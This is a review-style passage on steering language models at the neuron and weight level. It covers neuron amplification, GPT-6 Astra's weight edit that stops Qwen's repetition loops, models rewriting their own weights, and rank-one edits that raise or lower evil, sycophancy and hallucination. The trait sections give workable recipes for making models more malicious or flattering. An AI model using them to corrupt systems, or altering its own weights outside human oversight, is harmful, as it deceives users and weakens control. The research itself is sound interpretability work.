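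Liu also adjusted the predicted ceilings for depth, but the adjustments do not seem to have helped. On the published results, the adjusted ceilings have an average error of 0.14, the same as using a flat 0.83 for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.296 for the two Gemma neurons. The useful part of the theory is the budget, which puts neurons with very different column lengths on one scale.

Liu's predictions of whether each neuron would give coherent control did barely better than guessing. Liu was right about 11 of the 15 neurons. Ten did give control, so always answering "yes" would have been right about ten. Someone with a two-in-three chance of being right each time would score 11 or more about 40% of the time. Liu's advantage comes entirely from the two Gemma neurons, which Liu correctly expected to fail. For the other 13 neurons, Liu was right nine times, and "yes" would have been right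 ten times.

Two of the four mistakes involved neurons close to the end of the network, where too few layers remained for the injection to affect the behaviour. A third neuron had a weak effect, just short of the cutoff. Liu had rejected the fourth because a large fixed dose produced gibberish, but raising the dose gradually revealed a range that worked, so testing a single dose can miss a usable neuron.

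The trigger is the harder part to predict. Liu assumed 0.45 for nearly all of these neurons, but the observed values ranged from 0.22 to 0.70. Trying to predict control from the response to small doses also failed, because the neurons that gave control responded about as much as random neurons from the same layers. For now, finding the trigger means raising the dose until the behaviour changes.

### When the text gets worse before it collapses

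Text can deteriorate long before it turns into repetition. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) tried to make a fictional texting partner more guarded or more eager. They wrote eight pairs of guarded and eager replies, compared the activations the replies produced in Qwen3.5-4B, and chose neuron 7515 in layer 9. They then added a fixed amount to its activation, measured as a share of the typical residual stream length, much like g.

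Three language models rated the replies for distance on a scale from 1 to 5. Their averages were 1.08 to 1.17 without steering and 2.58 to 2.96 at a dose of 0.3. Three random neurons from the same layer had a clearly smaller effect, scoring between 1.17 and 2.00 at that dose. The experimenters also reversed the dose between messages on a fixed schedule. Of the 24 planned changes of mood, the raters detected 18 to 21, compared with 7 to 9 for a random neuron.

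At 0.5, the replies became vaguer instead of colder, and their coherence ratings fell. Liu's average collapse dose for the same model is 1.65. These results are compatible because Liu's test detects repetition, and a reply can be vague or off the point without repeating itself. Individual neurons also vary a lot. Chawla and Dhiman saw the replies collapse when they injected a random neuron at −0.5.

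There were side effects even at doses that worked. The unsteered character answered 9 times 6 correctly in all three trials. At a dose of 0.3 it did so once, and some steered replies were like "Who cares about math". The same dose had little effect on ordinary assistant tasks without the character prompt, where average warmth fell only from 3.28 to 3.06. So the neuron's effect depends on the prompt and isn't simply to control warmth.

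Chawla and Dhiman also tried four neurons from an online catalogue of such controls, and none produced the style they wanted. One labelled "Partner" made the model insert the word "partner", and one labelled "Secret obsession" produced repetitive, incoherent text. These results suggest that a neuron's label may not hold in a new setting, but they don't refute the catalogue, because the test covered only one character and one level of amplification.

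### Multiplying neurons that are already active

The multipliers that Stoehr and colleagues learned in 2024 scale whole activation vectors rather than individual neurons. Each multiplier applies to a particular position in the prompt, so the method requires prompts of equal length.

The learned multipliers did not transfer well. One task gave GPT-2 Small a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. On a score where 0 is perfect, the multipliers got −0.99 on the training prompts, −1.57 on new ones and −2.66 on reworded ones. Steering vectors with the same settings got −0.06, −0.12 and −2.16. A variant that calculated each multiplier from the activity itself did nearly as well as the steering vectors, and it worked on prompts of different lengths.

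A fixed multiplier is simpler, and it can work on a small group of neurons. Liu and colleagues doubled the activity of ten neurons in Qwen3.5-2B, which raised the share of false premises it corrected from 52% to 88% on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When a user kept pressing a wrong answer, the unmodified model gave in on 36.7% of 30 questions. Zeroing 20 neurons stopped it from giving in, but also made it less likely to correct a mistake in a single exchange.

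Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026), in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, asked when such multiplication is worth trying. They gave GPT-2 models 12 tasks, covering arithmetic, poetry, code and logic at three levels of difficulty. For each task they picked the neurons whose average activation rose most compared with neutral text, and multiplied their outputs without changing the weights. They tried all 24 layers, seven group sizes from 3 to 25 neurons, and 12 multipliers from 1.1 to 2.4. This made 2,016 combinations per task and 24,192 runs in total.

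Amplification helped mainly when the model initially gave the correct token a low probability. In the five tasks where that probability started below 0.07, it rose by 27.85% on average and by 70.3% at most. In the other seven, it started above 0.10 and rarely rose by more than 7%. Across the 12 tasks, the rank correlation between starting probability and improvement was −0.762, where −1 would mean that tasks with lower starting probabilities always improved more. The ordinary correlation was weaker, at −0.503, and not statistically significant.

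The correlation has only 12 data points, so it is less certain than it looks from the number of runs. Starting confidence also overlaps heavily with task type. All three arithmetic tasks were in the low group, and all the code and logic tasks were in the high group. Only poetry had tasks in both groups, which is too little to show that confidence predicts the result better than task type does.

The improvements are also relative to the starting probability. The arithmetic tasks started between 0.003 and 0.026, and even a 70.3% gain would raise 0.026 only to 0.044. The code tasks started as high as 0.51, where a 7% gain would raise the probability to 0.55, about twice as large an increase in percentage points.

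Softmax alone explains part of the pattern. Adding 0.25 to the correct token's logit raises a probability of 0.003 by about 28%, but a probability of 0.5 by only 12%. The reported difference is larger than that, so the amplified neurons probably affected the low-confidence tasks more. A preliminary test on Pythia-160M, another small model, gave an average gain of 179% on arithmetic, but the starting probabilities were between 0.0002 and 0.0032, and nearly tripling even the highest of these would leave the correct token below 1%.

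Akhtar and colleagues got more visible changes on 200 film-review sentences, which GPT-2 Medium had to label as positive or negative. Amplifying neurons in layer 21 raised accuracy by up to 59.1 percentage points on the 66 sentences where the model had been least sure, and changed nothing on the 45 where it had been most sure. However, accuracy on the uncertain sentences had been only 34.8%, so reversing every answer would have added 30 points. The best multipliers were around 12, far higher than those in the main experiment, and nobody has tested how multipliers that large affect longer texts.

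Multiplying 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 also lowered the fluency of generated poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 had no noticeable effect on arithmetic, probably because most arithmetic takes place in earlier layers.

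## An edit to 64 neurons that stops repetition loops

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stopped a much smaller language model, Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-0.8B, from getting stuck in repetition by editing the output weights of 64 neurons in each of two layers. For *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had asked Astra to make the small model better at mathematics without training it. Their approach, which they call weight-space programming, has a language model read and write a network's weights by reasoning about them, without gradients or an optimizer.

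Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. The developer warns about this in its notes on the model. Astra's instructions also mentioned looping as a possible problem, according to *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026), so Astra had a hint about where to look. It also had more than the raw weights to work from, since it could write Python programs and run Qwen on up to 50 batches of problems or texts, according to *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026).

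### Finding a direction and reversing it

Barry (2026) retraced the edit in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, using Astra's full public logs. Astra first wrote four pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair covered the same reasoning, but one made progress and the other looped. Qwen processed all eight, and Astra recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token. It then subtracted the average vector for the productive texts from the average for the looping texts and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a "loop direction", u, along which the residual stream shifts when the model loops.

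Astra then changed columns of the down-projection matrices in layers 15 and 19. For a column w, the dot product u·w is how far the neuron pushes the stream toward looping per unit of activation. The edit subtracts a multiple α of that push:

w′ = w − α(u·w)u

Suppose a column writes 0.1 along u. Setting α = 1 reduces this to zero, while α = 6 changes it to 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so the neuron now pushes away from looping five times as hard as it used to push toward it. The column's component at right angles to u stays the same.

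Astra's edit adds a chosen direction, u, to the existing weights with a negative sign. Only the part of a column along u grows, and that part also changes sign. Turning a neuron up would instead scale everything the neuron writes.

Astra found a good α by trial and error on practice problems:

| α | Columns edited in each layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | about 9% |
| 1 | all 3,584 | 33% |
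| 2 | all 3,584 | 43% |
| 3 | all 3,584 | 48% |
| 6 | 64 | 55% |

Removing the direction helped a lot, but reversing it helped more. An edit along a random direction reached only 12.5%. Each test used a fresh batch of problems, so some smaller differences could be due to chance. The final edit used the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most along u in looping text. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit covered 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the model. Finding u took Astra 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and α took about eight hours.

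The edit acts through the neurons' activations, so it has a larger effect when they are more active. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that these neurons write 40% to 56% more along u in looping text than in answers that finish. In looping text, the edit lowered the residual stream's alignment with u from 0.21 to 0.07 in layer 15 and from 0.24 to 0.10 in layer 19. These shifts are about half the size of those required for Liu's language and arithmetic switches in other models, which may be one reason the text stays coherent.

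TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, an online demonstration, suggests how the edited model gets out of a loop. In four recorded loops, 0.4% of tokens had a probability below 90% under the original weights, compared with 15.9% under the edited weights on the same text. Sampling therefore has many more chances to draw a different token.

### Why this did not add mathematical skill

Takehi and colleagues reported these results for the final edit:

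| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition problems | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, instruction following | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The effect of the released edit is easy to reproduce. Barry measured 50.9% on MATH-500 and Syed 55.7%. It is less clear how reliably Astra can find such an edit. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that the experimenters ran Astra only once for each budget of forward passes. With 25 passes instead of 50, its edit raised MATH-500 only to 14.1%. IFEval reached 39.9%, below the 49.0% Astra achieved with 10 passes.

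Most of the gain came from letting the model finish its answers. Before the edit, 93% of its answers to MATH-500 ran out of tokens, whether or not the problem was within its ability. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, and raised its math score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. This fits the idea that the Qwen edit stopped the loops without teaching any mathematics, but it is weak evidence on its own because Gemma is a different model and about a third of the size.

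Astra's edit is better tested with Qwen's thinking mode off, because the unedited model then has little chance to loop. In Syed's test, the unedited model scored 41.0% on MATH-500 with thinking off. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) describes an audit by Carlos Toledo in which it scored 44%, and Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites a re-run with scores of 44% to 52% at the original token limit. Thinking is off by default in this model, so a user who never changed the setting would already have had most of the improvement. With thinking off, the edit lowered the score in Syed's test slightly, from 41.0% to 37.2%, which could be chance.

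The edited model's answers are still very long, with a median of 23,000 tokens on MATH-500 in Syed's run. It finished and correctly answered 6.7% of the problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 27.5% with 16,384 and 52.1% with 32,768. Syed suggests that the edit may also improve the model's reasoning, partly because 76.8% of the finished answers were right. But about a third of the answers never finished, and those were probably for the harder problems, so that figure overstates the model's accuracy. The edit may also raise scores by letting the model make use of 20,000 more tokens, without improving its reasoning.

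### Choosing the edit with a linear program

Every edited column changes by some multiple of the same vector u, so the change to the whole matrix has the form

ΔW = u vᵀ

where v holds one number per neuron and is zero for neurons left alone. This is a rank-one change. At a token where the neurons' activations are h, it adds (v·h)u to the residual stream. A good v makes v·h strongly negative in loops and keeps it near zero elsewhere.

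Barry realized that Astra had spent hours solving this by trial and error when it is a linear program, a standard type of problem for which fast solvers exist. The solver looks for the v that does the following:

minimize Σⱼ|vⱼ|
subject to v·h ≤ −δ for looping tokens
and |v·h| ≤ ε for productive tokens

Here δ is the smallest acceptable push away from looping, and ε is the largest acceptable disturbance to normal reasoning. In practice no v meets every condition, so the program adds a penalty for each violation. Minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries of v to exactly zero, so the solution determines which neurons to edit as well as how much to edit each one.

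In an invented example, neuron A has an activation of 2 in loops and 0.1 elsewhere, while neuron B has an activation of 2 everywhere. Setting A's entry in v to −0.5 pushes looping tokens by −1 and productive ones by only −0.05. Setting B's entry to −0.5 pushes both by −1, so A is the better choice under the linear program. Astra's rule picked the neurons that wrote the most along u in looping text, with no built-in penalty for neurons like B that are just as active elsewhere.

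Barry kept the eight neurons with the largest effect in each layer and solved the program again for those alone. Each solve took about a minute.

| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

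(Astra's edit covers 131,072 positions, but rounding left 884 of them at their old values.)

The linear program did about as well as Astra while changing one eighth as many weights. The edit in the last row takes its direction, u, from Qwen's own output instead of from Astra. A simple repetition detector labelled the tokens, and u is the difference between the two averages. Barry still took the choice of layers from Astra, so the solver replaced most of the search but not all of it.

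ZhiW found that building the direction from short invented texts, as Astra did, works substantially better than building it from Qwen's real output. Barry's results only partly support this. The automatic direction scored about four points lower on the two math tests and slightly higher on IFEval.

### Were the weights the right place to intervene?

Multiplying out the edited matrix gives

(W + u vᵀ)h = Wh + (v·h)u

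Leaving W alone and adding (v·h)u to the layer's output therefore gives exactly the same result, so the edit is equivalent to a steering vector whose strength depends on the neurons' activations. ZhiW makes this argument on behalf of four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who improved the edit by training the part that sets the strength and keeping u fixed. Barry also reports that a steering vector has the same effect as the weight edit. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, had already derived a first-order equivalence between changing weights and changing activations. The equivalence is exact for a rank-one change to a single matrix.

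The loop fix therefore did not require changing the weights. Editing them is convenient because the saved model then runs on ordinary software with no extra step. It can also make a change easier to inspect. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a related study in which strong models edited weaker ones for other tasks, concludes that the method "adds legibility, not accuracy".

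Layers 15 and 19 were not essential either. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes an edit to the same model that changed 1,023 values in one column of the last layer, and Syed reports that it gained 29.45 points on MATH-500. One rerun of that experiment changed about one million values in the matrix containing that column, and another changed about two million.

Syed used ordinary training to find another fix, this one in the first three layers. The method used gradients to pick 1,398 weights, then trained only those on Qwen's own correct answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the MATH-500 score rose from 15.4% to 42.9%. Training 1,398 random weights raised it only to 16.3%. At about 140,000 weights, however, random weights worked as well as selected ones, so the small size of Astra's edit does not in itself show that the edit is precise.

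Most of the 1,398 weights were in four columns whose input was nearly constant from token to token. Changing such a column adds almost the same vector at every token, as an ordinary steering vector does. Syed tested this by training only those four columns and then replacing the trained change with three fixed vectors. On 96 problems, the fixed vectors scored 45.8%, compared with 42.7% for the edited weights and 11.5% for the original model. The fixed vectors did not fully reproduce the edit, since only 57 answers finished, compared with 69 for the edited weights.

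### Combining two edits at different strengths

Syed also added a larger trained edit, of 139,750 weights, to Astra's edit and varied its strength. This is a real test of a multiplier on a weight difference, though only at values up to 1:

| Strength of the trained edit | Finished and correct | Hit the limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Astra's edit alone) | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| 0.25 | 59.8% | 20.9% | 17,483 |
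| 0.5 | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |
| 1 | 49.7% | 0.5% | 4,382 |

Answers get steadily shorter as the strength rises, but accuracy peaks at half strength and then drops because the model begins to stop before it has worked out the answer. Judging only by how often the model finished would have favored full strength. Syed picked the best strength on the test problems themselves, so 62.2% is probably a little high, but the gains at both partial strengths are too large for that to explain.

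### Models that edit their own weights

Later in November, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave models a similar task with their own weights in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They used four Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. In each session, a model received its graded answers to practice math problems, wrote Python code to read and change a copy of its weights, and could run that copy up to 20 times. The edited and unedited versions answered the same problems with the same random seeds.

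The software blocked gradients and optimizers. It also rejected edits that only rescaled a whole matrix, because such edits would act like a change in sampling temperature.

In one session, the 27B model compared its internal activity on 20 answers that finished and 20 that ran out of tokens. It then weakened the direction between them in layer 8, using the same formula as Astra but with α = 0.05 instead of 6. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a barely statistically significant gain. Its previous attempts, in later layers, had done harm, and in one test an edit corrected one answer but made six correct ones wrong.

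Fan and colleagues then added a check on reserved problems before the model decided whether to keep an edit. Over eight sessions, the model kept three edits and withdrew from the other five sessions. Two of the three raised accuracy significantly, by 4.0 and 6.6 points. The larger gain came from adding 0.5 to one constant in every linear-attention layer, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens. Every session started from the original weights, so later edits did not build on earlier ones. Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as rising from session to session, but the sessions were closer to eight separate attempts than to a model repeatedly improving itself.

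The other task was to repair a damaged copy. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of the down-projection matrix in layer 30 with random numbers 200 times larger than the matrix's normal spread, and the copy stopped solving any problems. The undamaged 27B model acted as the editor and was told only that some values were corrupt. It found that the largest weight in that matrix was 1,397 times the median, while no other output matrix had a ratio above 163. It then capped all weights in that matrix and 19 others at 15 times the median.

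Accuracy on unseen math problems recovered from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Accuracy on six image tests rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, or 83% of the original accuracy, even though the editor had used only text. In a control, capping the layer 30 matrix alone restored math accuracy to 55.0%. The other 19 changes were side effects of an overly broad repair and lowered math accuracy by 22 points.

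The capped rows still held random numbers unrelated to the original weights, yet the copy recovered almost completely in the control. The size of the numbers had therefore caused nearly all the damage, and losing the original contents of the eight rows hardly mattered. The fault was also easy to find, since a routine scan for oversized weights would have caught it.

The smaller models failed at both tasks. The 2B model made no edits. The 4B and 9B models added random noise to their weights, and neither could repair its damaged copy. The 4B model's edits to itself lowered its score from 44.1% to zero in its own tests, and it withdrew them. The 9B model submitted an edit that lowered its score from 47.5% to zero on unseen problems. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not have revealed the loss.

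Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair results support this, but the evidence on self-improvement is less clear. At the 16,384-token limit used for all four sizes, the 27B model also failed to improve itself and withdrew its edit after seven runs. It succeeded only with a 4,096-token limit, which made tests quicker and let it use all 20 runs. The 4B and 9B models failed despite using 19 and 20 runs, so a shortage of tests does not explain the result. However, each smaller model had only one session per task, and the 27B model's results varied considerably between sessions.

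## Weight changes that raise or lower a personality trait

Rank-one changes can also alter a model's apparent personality. In September 2026, Perin and colleagues used them to raise or lower models' levels of evil, sycophancy (flattery and quick agreement) and hallucination (inventing facts). They call each change a training-free task vector because computing it only requires running the original model on contrasting prompts.

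### From contrasting prompts to a weight change

For each trait, the researchers combined 20 questions with ten system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message). Five of the prompts instruct the model to show the trait, and five instruct it not to. The model answered each of the 200 combinations ten times, and a second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence or did not follow the system prompt.

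They then ran the model over the remaining answers and averaged its activations at each attention block they planned to edit. The difference between the averages with and without the trait, scaled to length 1, gives a steering vector, s̄, as with Astra's loop direction.

The edit changes W, the matrix through which an attention block writes to the residual stream. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits W into a list of input directions vᵢ, each with a strength σᵢ and an output direction uᵢ:

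W = Σᵢ σᵢ·uᵢ·vᵢᵀ

In other words, W measures how much of its input lies along vᵢ, multiplies that by σᵢ, and writes the result along uᵢ. The new update keeps the input directions and strengths but makes all of them write along s̄:

q = Σᵢ sign(μ·vᵢ)·σᵢ·vᵢ
W′ = W + α·s̄·qᵀ

Here μ is the average input to W in the collected answers. The signs keep the terms from cancelling for this average input, so q·μ equals Σᵢ σᵢ|μ·vᵢ|, which can't be negative. A positive α therefore pushes toward the trait on average, and a negative α pushes away from it.

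The update s̄qᵀ always has the same Frobenius norm as W. The vᵢ are perpendicular and have length 1, so the length of q is √(Σσᵢ²), which is also the norm of W. Since s̄ has length 1, multiplying q by it leaves the norm unchanged. If W had only two strengths, 3 and 4, both norms would be 5. Because the norms match, layers whose weights differ in scale can use the same α.

The values of α that worked were only 0.03 to 0.05, but a rank-one change puts its whole norm into one output direction. For example, a hypothetical matrix with 4,096 directions, all of strength 1, has a norm of 64. If the average input lies equally along all of them, an α of 0.04 adds a vector 2.56 times as long as the matrix's normal output for that input, but typically only about 0.04 times as long for an unrelated input. The edit therefore behaves like a steering vector that is strong on text resembling the collected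 answers and weak elsewhere.

The construction is also linear. For a given W and μ, q does not depend on the trait, so

β·s̄₁qᵀ + γ·s̄₂qᵀ = (β·s̄₁ + γ·s̄₂)qᵀ

Adding two weight changes is then the same as adding the steering vectors first and making one weight change from the sum. This is only approximately true across traits, because Perin and colleagues estimated μ separately from each trait's answers. A different μ can flip some of the signs in q, and an input along a direction whose sign flips pushes toward one trait and away from the other. The linearity also applies only to the weights, so doubling α does not necessarily double the trait score.

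### Raising a trait

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each edited model answered each of 20 evaluation questions ten times, without any instruction to show the trait. The comparison included a steering vector added at one layer and the method from *Steer2Edit* (2026), which also turns steering vectors into rank-one weight edits but uses a formula to divide the strength among the model's components. It also included task vectors made by fine-tuning each model for five epochs on its own answers that showed the trait.

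| Model and trait | Unedited | Steering vector | *Steer2Edit* | Training-free task vector | Trained task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.00 | 14.06 | 26.69 | 63.26 | 95.62 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17.03 | 61.51 | 89.25 | 98.55 | 94.54 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 3.60 | 63.86 | 81.44 | 94.64 | 89.55 |
| Qwen, evil | 0.00 | 8.58 | 5.04 | 61.96 | 74.45 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11.46 | 88.96 | 94.23 | 99.80 | 73.98 |
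| Qwen, sycophancy | 4.35 | 90.46 | 50.39 | 89.78 | 60.13 |

Evil was the only trait that the trained vectors raised more than the training-free edit did. In Llama, the trained evil vector lowered accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 77.10% to 59.97%, while the training-free edit lowered it only to 76.42%. In the other five cases, the trained vector lowered GSM8K accuracy by less than five points, and in four of those it kept more accuracy than the training-free edit did.

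The method also worked on other models and traits. It raised the evil score to 84.00 in Gemma-4-E2B and 68.51 in the larger Ministral-3-14B. The humour score rose from almost zero to 79.16 in Llama and 88.39 in Qwen, with little change in GSM8K scores.

These averages can hide large differences between questions. According to Perin and colleagues, middling scores often come from a nearly two-peaked pattern, in which some prompts reliably bring out the trait and others barely do. A score of 63 for evil therefore more likely reflects very malicious answers to many questions than moderately malicious answers to all of them.

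The researchers describe no search over λ for the trained vectors, although they tried five values of α for their own method. A λ below 1 might have preserved some of Llama's mathematical ability and still beaten 63.26. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) varied λ for trained trait vectors. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on dialogues showing a high or low level of each of the "Big Five" traits used in human psychology, such as agreeableness, and multiplied the ten resulting weight differences by values of λ from 0.1 to 2.0. The correlation between λ and the trait score was above 0.9, and the trait kept getting stronger past λ = 1. With the low-agreeableness vector at λ = 1, the model expressed interest only in people who could help it. At λ = 2, its output included a threat to discard the user "like the trash you are". Scores on an instruction-following test stayed stable over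 the whole range.

A plain instruction may raise a trait about as well as any of these edits. Perin and colleagues did not test prompting as a competing method, but their tests of subtraction began with unedited models given system prompts that asked for the trait. Llama scored 95.42 for evil with these prompts, with a coherence of 90.72. With the training-free edit, it scored 63.26, with a coherence of 70.55. Prompting also produced a higher evil score in Qwen. The edit produced higher scores for hallucination and sycophancy, by 1 to 25 points, but the prompted text was more coherent in all six combinations of model and trait.

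This fits the results of a wider comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. No activation-steering method made the models express a requested concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects. Both intended and unintended effects generally grew as the strength increased. The comparison did not test the edit to attention weights, but that edit adds the same kind of vector.

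### Lowering and combining traits

To test subtraction, Perin and colleagues reversed the sign of each α they had selected for addition. They then used system prompts that asked for the trait, so that there was something to suppress. For combined edits, they added the weight changes together. These are the results for Llama:

| Edit subtracted | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | GSM8K | Coherence on sycophancy prompts |
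|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.42 | 97.53 | 92.06 | 77.10 | 89.48 |
| Evil | 0.49 | 93.79 | 71.32 | 76.72 | 92.77 |
| Hallucination | 26.22 | 1.85 | 50.57 | 78.54 | 84.14 |
| Sycophancy | 63.29 | 89.27 | 14.62 | 77.03 | 90.24 |
| All three | 0.03 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 79.15 | 61.14 |

Each edit nearly eliminated the trait it targeted, though some sycophancy remained. The trained task vectors left more of each trait, with scores of 8.59 for evil, 26.02 for hallucination and 32.29 for sycophancy.

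The edits are not very specific to their target traits. Subtracting the hallucination direction also removed most of the evil and nearly half of the sycophancy, while subtracting the evil direction barely affected hallucination. In Qwen, subtracting hallucination lowered evil from 69.85 to 0.02, slightly below the score from the edit meant for evil. One reason may be that the hallucination edit was larger. In Llama, it used an α of 0.03 in 17 layers, for a total of 0.51, while the evil edit used 0.04 in six layers, for a total of 0.24. The totals for Qwen are similar. A test with equal totals would show whether the hallucination direction itself affects more traits.

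Combining all three edits in Llama lowered sycophancy from 14.62 to 1.94, but coherence on the same prompts fell by 29 points, well below the minimum of 70 that the researchers had required when selecting the edits. GSM8K accuracy rose slightly, so it did not reveal the loss of coherence. In Qwen, all three trait scores fell to 0.81 or less and coherence stayed above 83, but GSM8K accuracy dropped from 78.54% to 69.60%.

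Trained vectors were harder to combine. Subtracting all three from Llama left the hallucination score at 44.71, higher than when only the hallucination vector was subtracted, and cut the GSM8K score to 32.90%. Sun and colleagues found similar interference when adding traits. With five of their vectors in one model, the average correlation between λ and the trait score was only 0.58. Randomly dropping half the entries in each vector and doubling the rest raised the correlation to 0.65, still below the 0.83 they got from prompts. Their vectors overlapped considerably, with cosine similarities above 0.3, probably because each also encoded the general style of the training dialogues.

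The same overlap interferes with subtraction. Subtracting a "low extraversion" vector should make a model more extraverted. Sun and colleagues report that subtracting low-trait vectors raised the scores, but their results show all five scores below those of the unedited model. The replies also included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", which suggests that subtraction removed some of the model's ability to hold a personal conversation. The training-free method may avoid part of this problem because its steering vector is the difference between two sets of answers to the same questions, so whatever the answers have in common cancels out.

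Perin and colleagues tested combinations of their vectors only for suppressing traits. It is still unknown whether adding two of the vectors produces a model with both traits.

### What happens at higher strengths

For each method, the table of raised traits gives the strongest result with an average coherence of at least 70. This rule doesn't show how far past its best setting a method stays coherent, and it favours edits close to the minimum. The two evil edits scored 70.55 in Llama and 70.93 in Qwen, and the hallucination edit in Llama scored 73.90. A minimum of 75, which other researchers have used, would have excluded all three. For Llama, the standard deviation across questions was 17.36, so many individual questions must have scored below 70 even though the average did not.

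The sweep covered α from 0.01 to 0.05. In four of the six cases, the selected value was below 0.05, so every larger value tested must have either lowered the trait score or broken the coherence rule. In the other two, Llama's sycophancy and Qwen's hallucination, the selected value was 0.05 and coherence was still about 84 or 85, so the sweep stopped before reaching the limit for those traits.

In further sweeps on Llama over groups of four layers, edits to the middle layers raised the traits most, with a smaller second peak in the last layers. Coherence fell most in roughly the same places. In some groups, a larger α kept lowering coherence after the trait score had nearly stopped rising. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, mostly stayed flat as α increased.

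*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's MMLU score can stay nearly flat while its text becomes incoherent. The researchers added steering vectors for six traits to the same two models, without changing any weights. For every trait except hallucination, MMLU changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. Scores on an instruction-following test did fall, but only after coherence had collapsed. Coherence also fell sooner and more steeply when a trait was amplified than when it was suppressed, probably because very malicious or comical answers are further from what the model normally writes.

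Perin and colleagues compared their weight edit with a steering vector at the same layer over a range of coefficients. The edit gave a better trade-off between the trait and MMLU, and they conclude that the advantage comes from putting the change in the weights. However, MMLU is a poor measure of damage here. As with the loop fix, a steering vector whose strength varied with the input in the same way would have exactly the same effect as the edit. If the advantage is real, it more likely comes from this variation than from changing the weights.

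The choice of component has a clearer effect. In Llama, Perin and colleagues got weaker traits and less coherent text when they edited the feed-forward down-projections instead of the attention output matrices. Editing both was not consistently better than editing attention alone. Izawa and colleagues traced much of the models' style to three attention heads, which are parallel units within an attention block. These heads are in layer 14 of Llama and layer 20 of Qwen, in or next to the layers that Perin and colleagues edited. In Qwen, steering only these heads gave an average humour score of 60.7 across settings with coherence of at least 80, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the feed-forward block.

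### Requesting a particular score

In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested setting a trait to a chosen level, which is a different task from raising it as far as possible. They changed the model's activations and left its weights alone. To do this, they trained a small separate network that takes a description of a trait as input and shifts the residual stream toward that trait, with one adjustable strength.

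The researchers requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for seven traits in each of three models, or 28 requests per model. To choose the strength of the weight change, they first measured the average trait score on ten questions at 13 strengths. They then fitted a curve that never decreases and read off the strength at which it reached the requested score. With the strength fixed at that value, they generated ten answers to each of ten new questions.

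| Model | Requests within the curve's range | Average error, in points | Within range and coherence at least 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 28 | 6.1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 28 | 6.2 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 of 28 | 4.7 | 13 |

The average errors exclude the third of requests whose targets the curves could not reach. Of the remaining 56, 30 came within five points of the target and 12 missed by more than ten. A request for a score of 40 gave 40.01 for humour in Gemma but 23.87 for evil in Qwen. The largest miss was for hallucination in Qwen, where a request for 80 gave 61.31.

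Evil is hard to set in Qwen partly because the score rises so quickly with strength. Raising the strength from 1.47 to 2.14 moved the score from 7.51 to 54.28, so a small error in the curve relating strength to score caused a large error in the score. In Llama, raising the strength from 0.63 to 2.43 moved evil only from 21.66 to 39.34. Further training of the Qwen controller also shifted the curves. The strength required for a requested sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. Anyone using such a control would need to remeasure the curve after each update.

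A requested score also applies to the average over many answers, and single answers can be far from it. In one example from Llama, requests for 20, 40, 60 and 80 on sycophancy produced answers to the same question that scored 14.6, 83.4, 85.9 and 84.3. One example is weak evidence, but this one resembles the two-peaked pattern in the weight edits. The strength may partly control how often the model is sycophantic, more than how sycophantic it is when it flatters the user.

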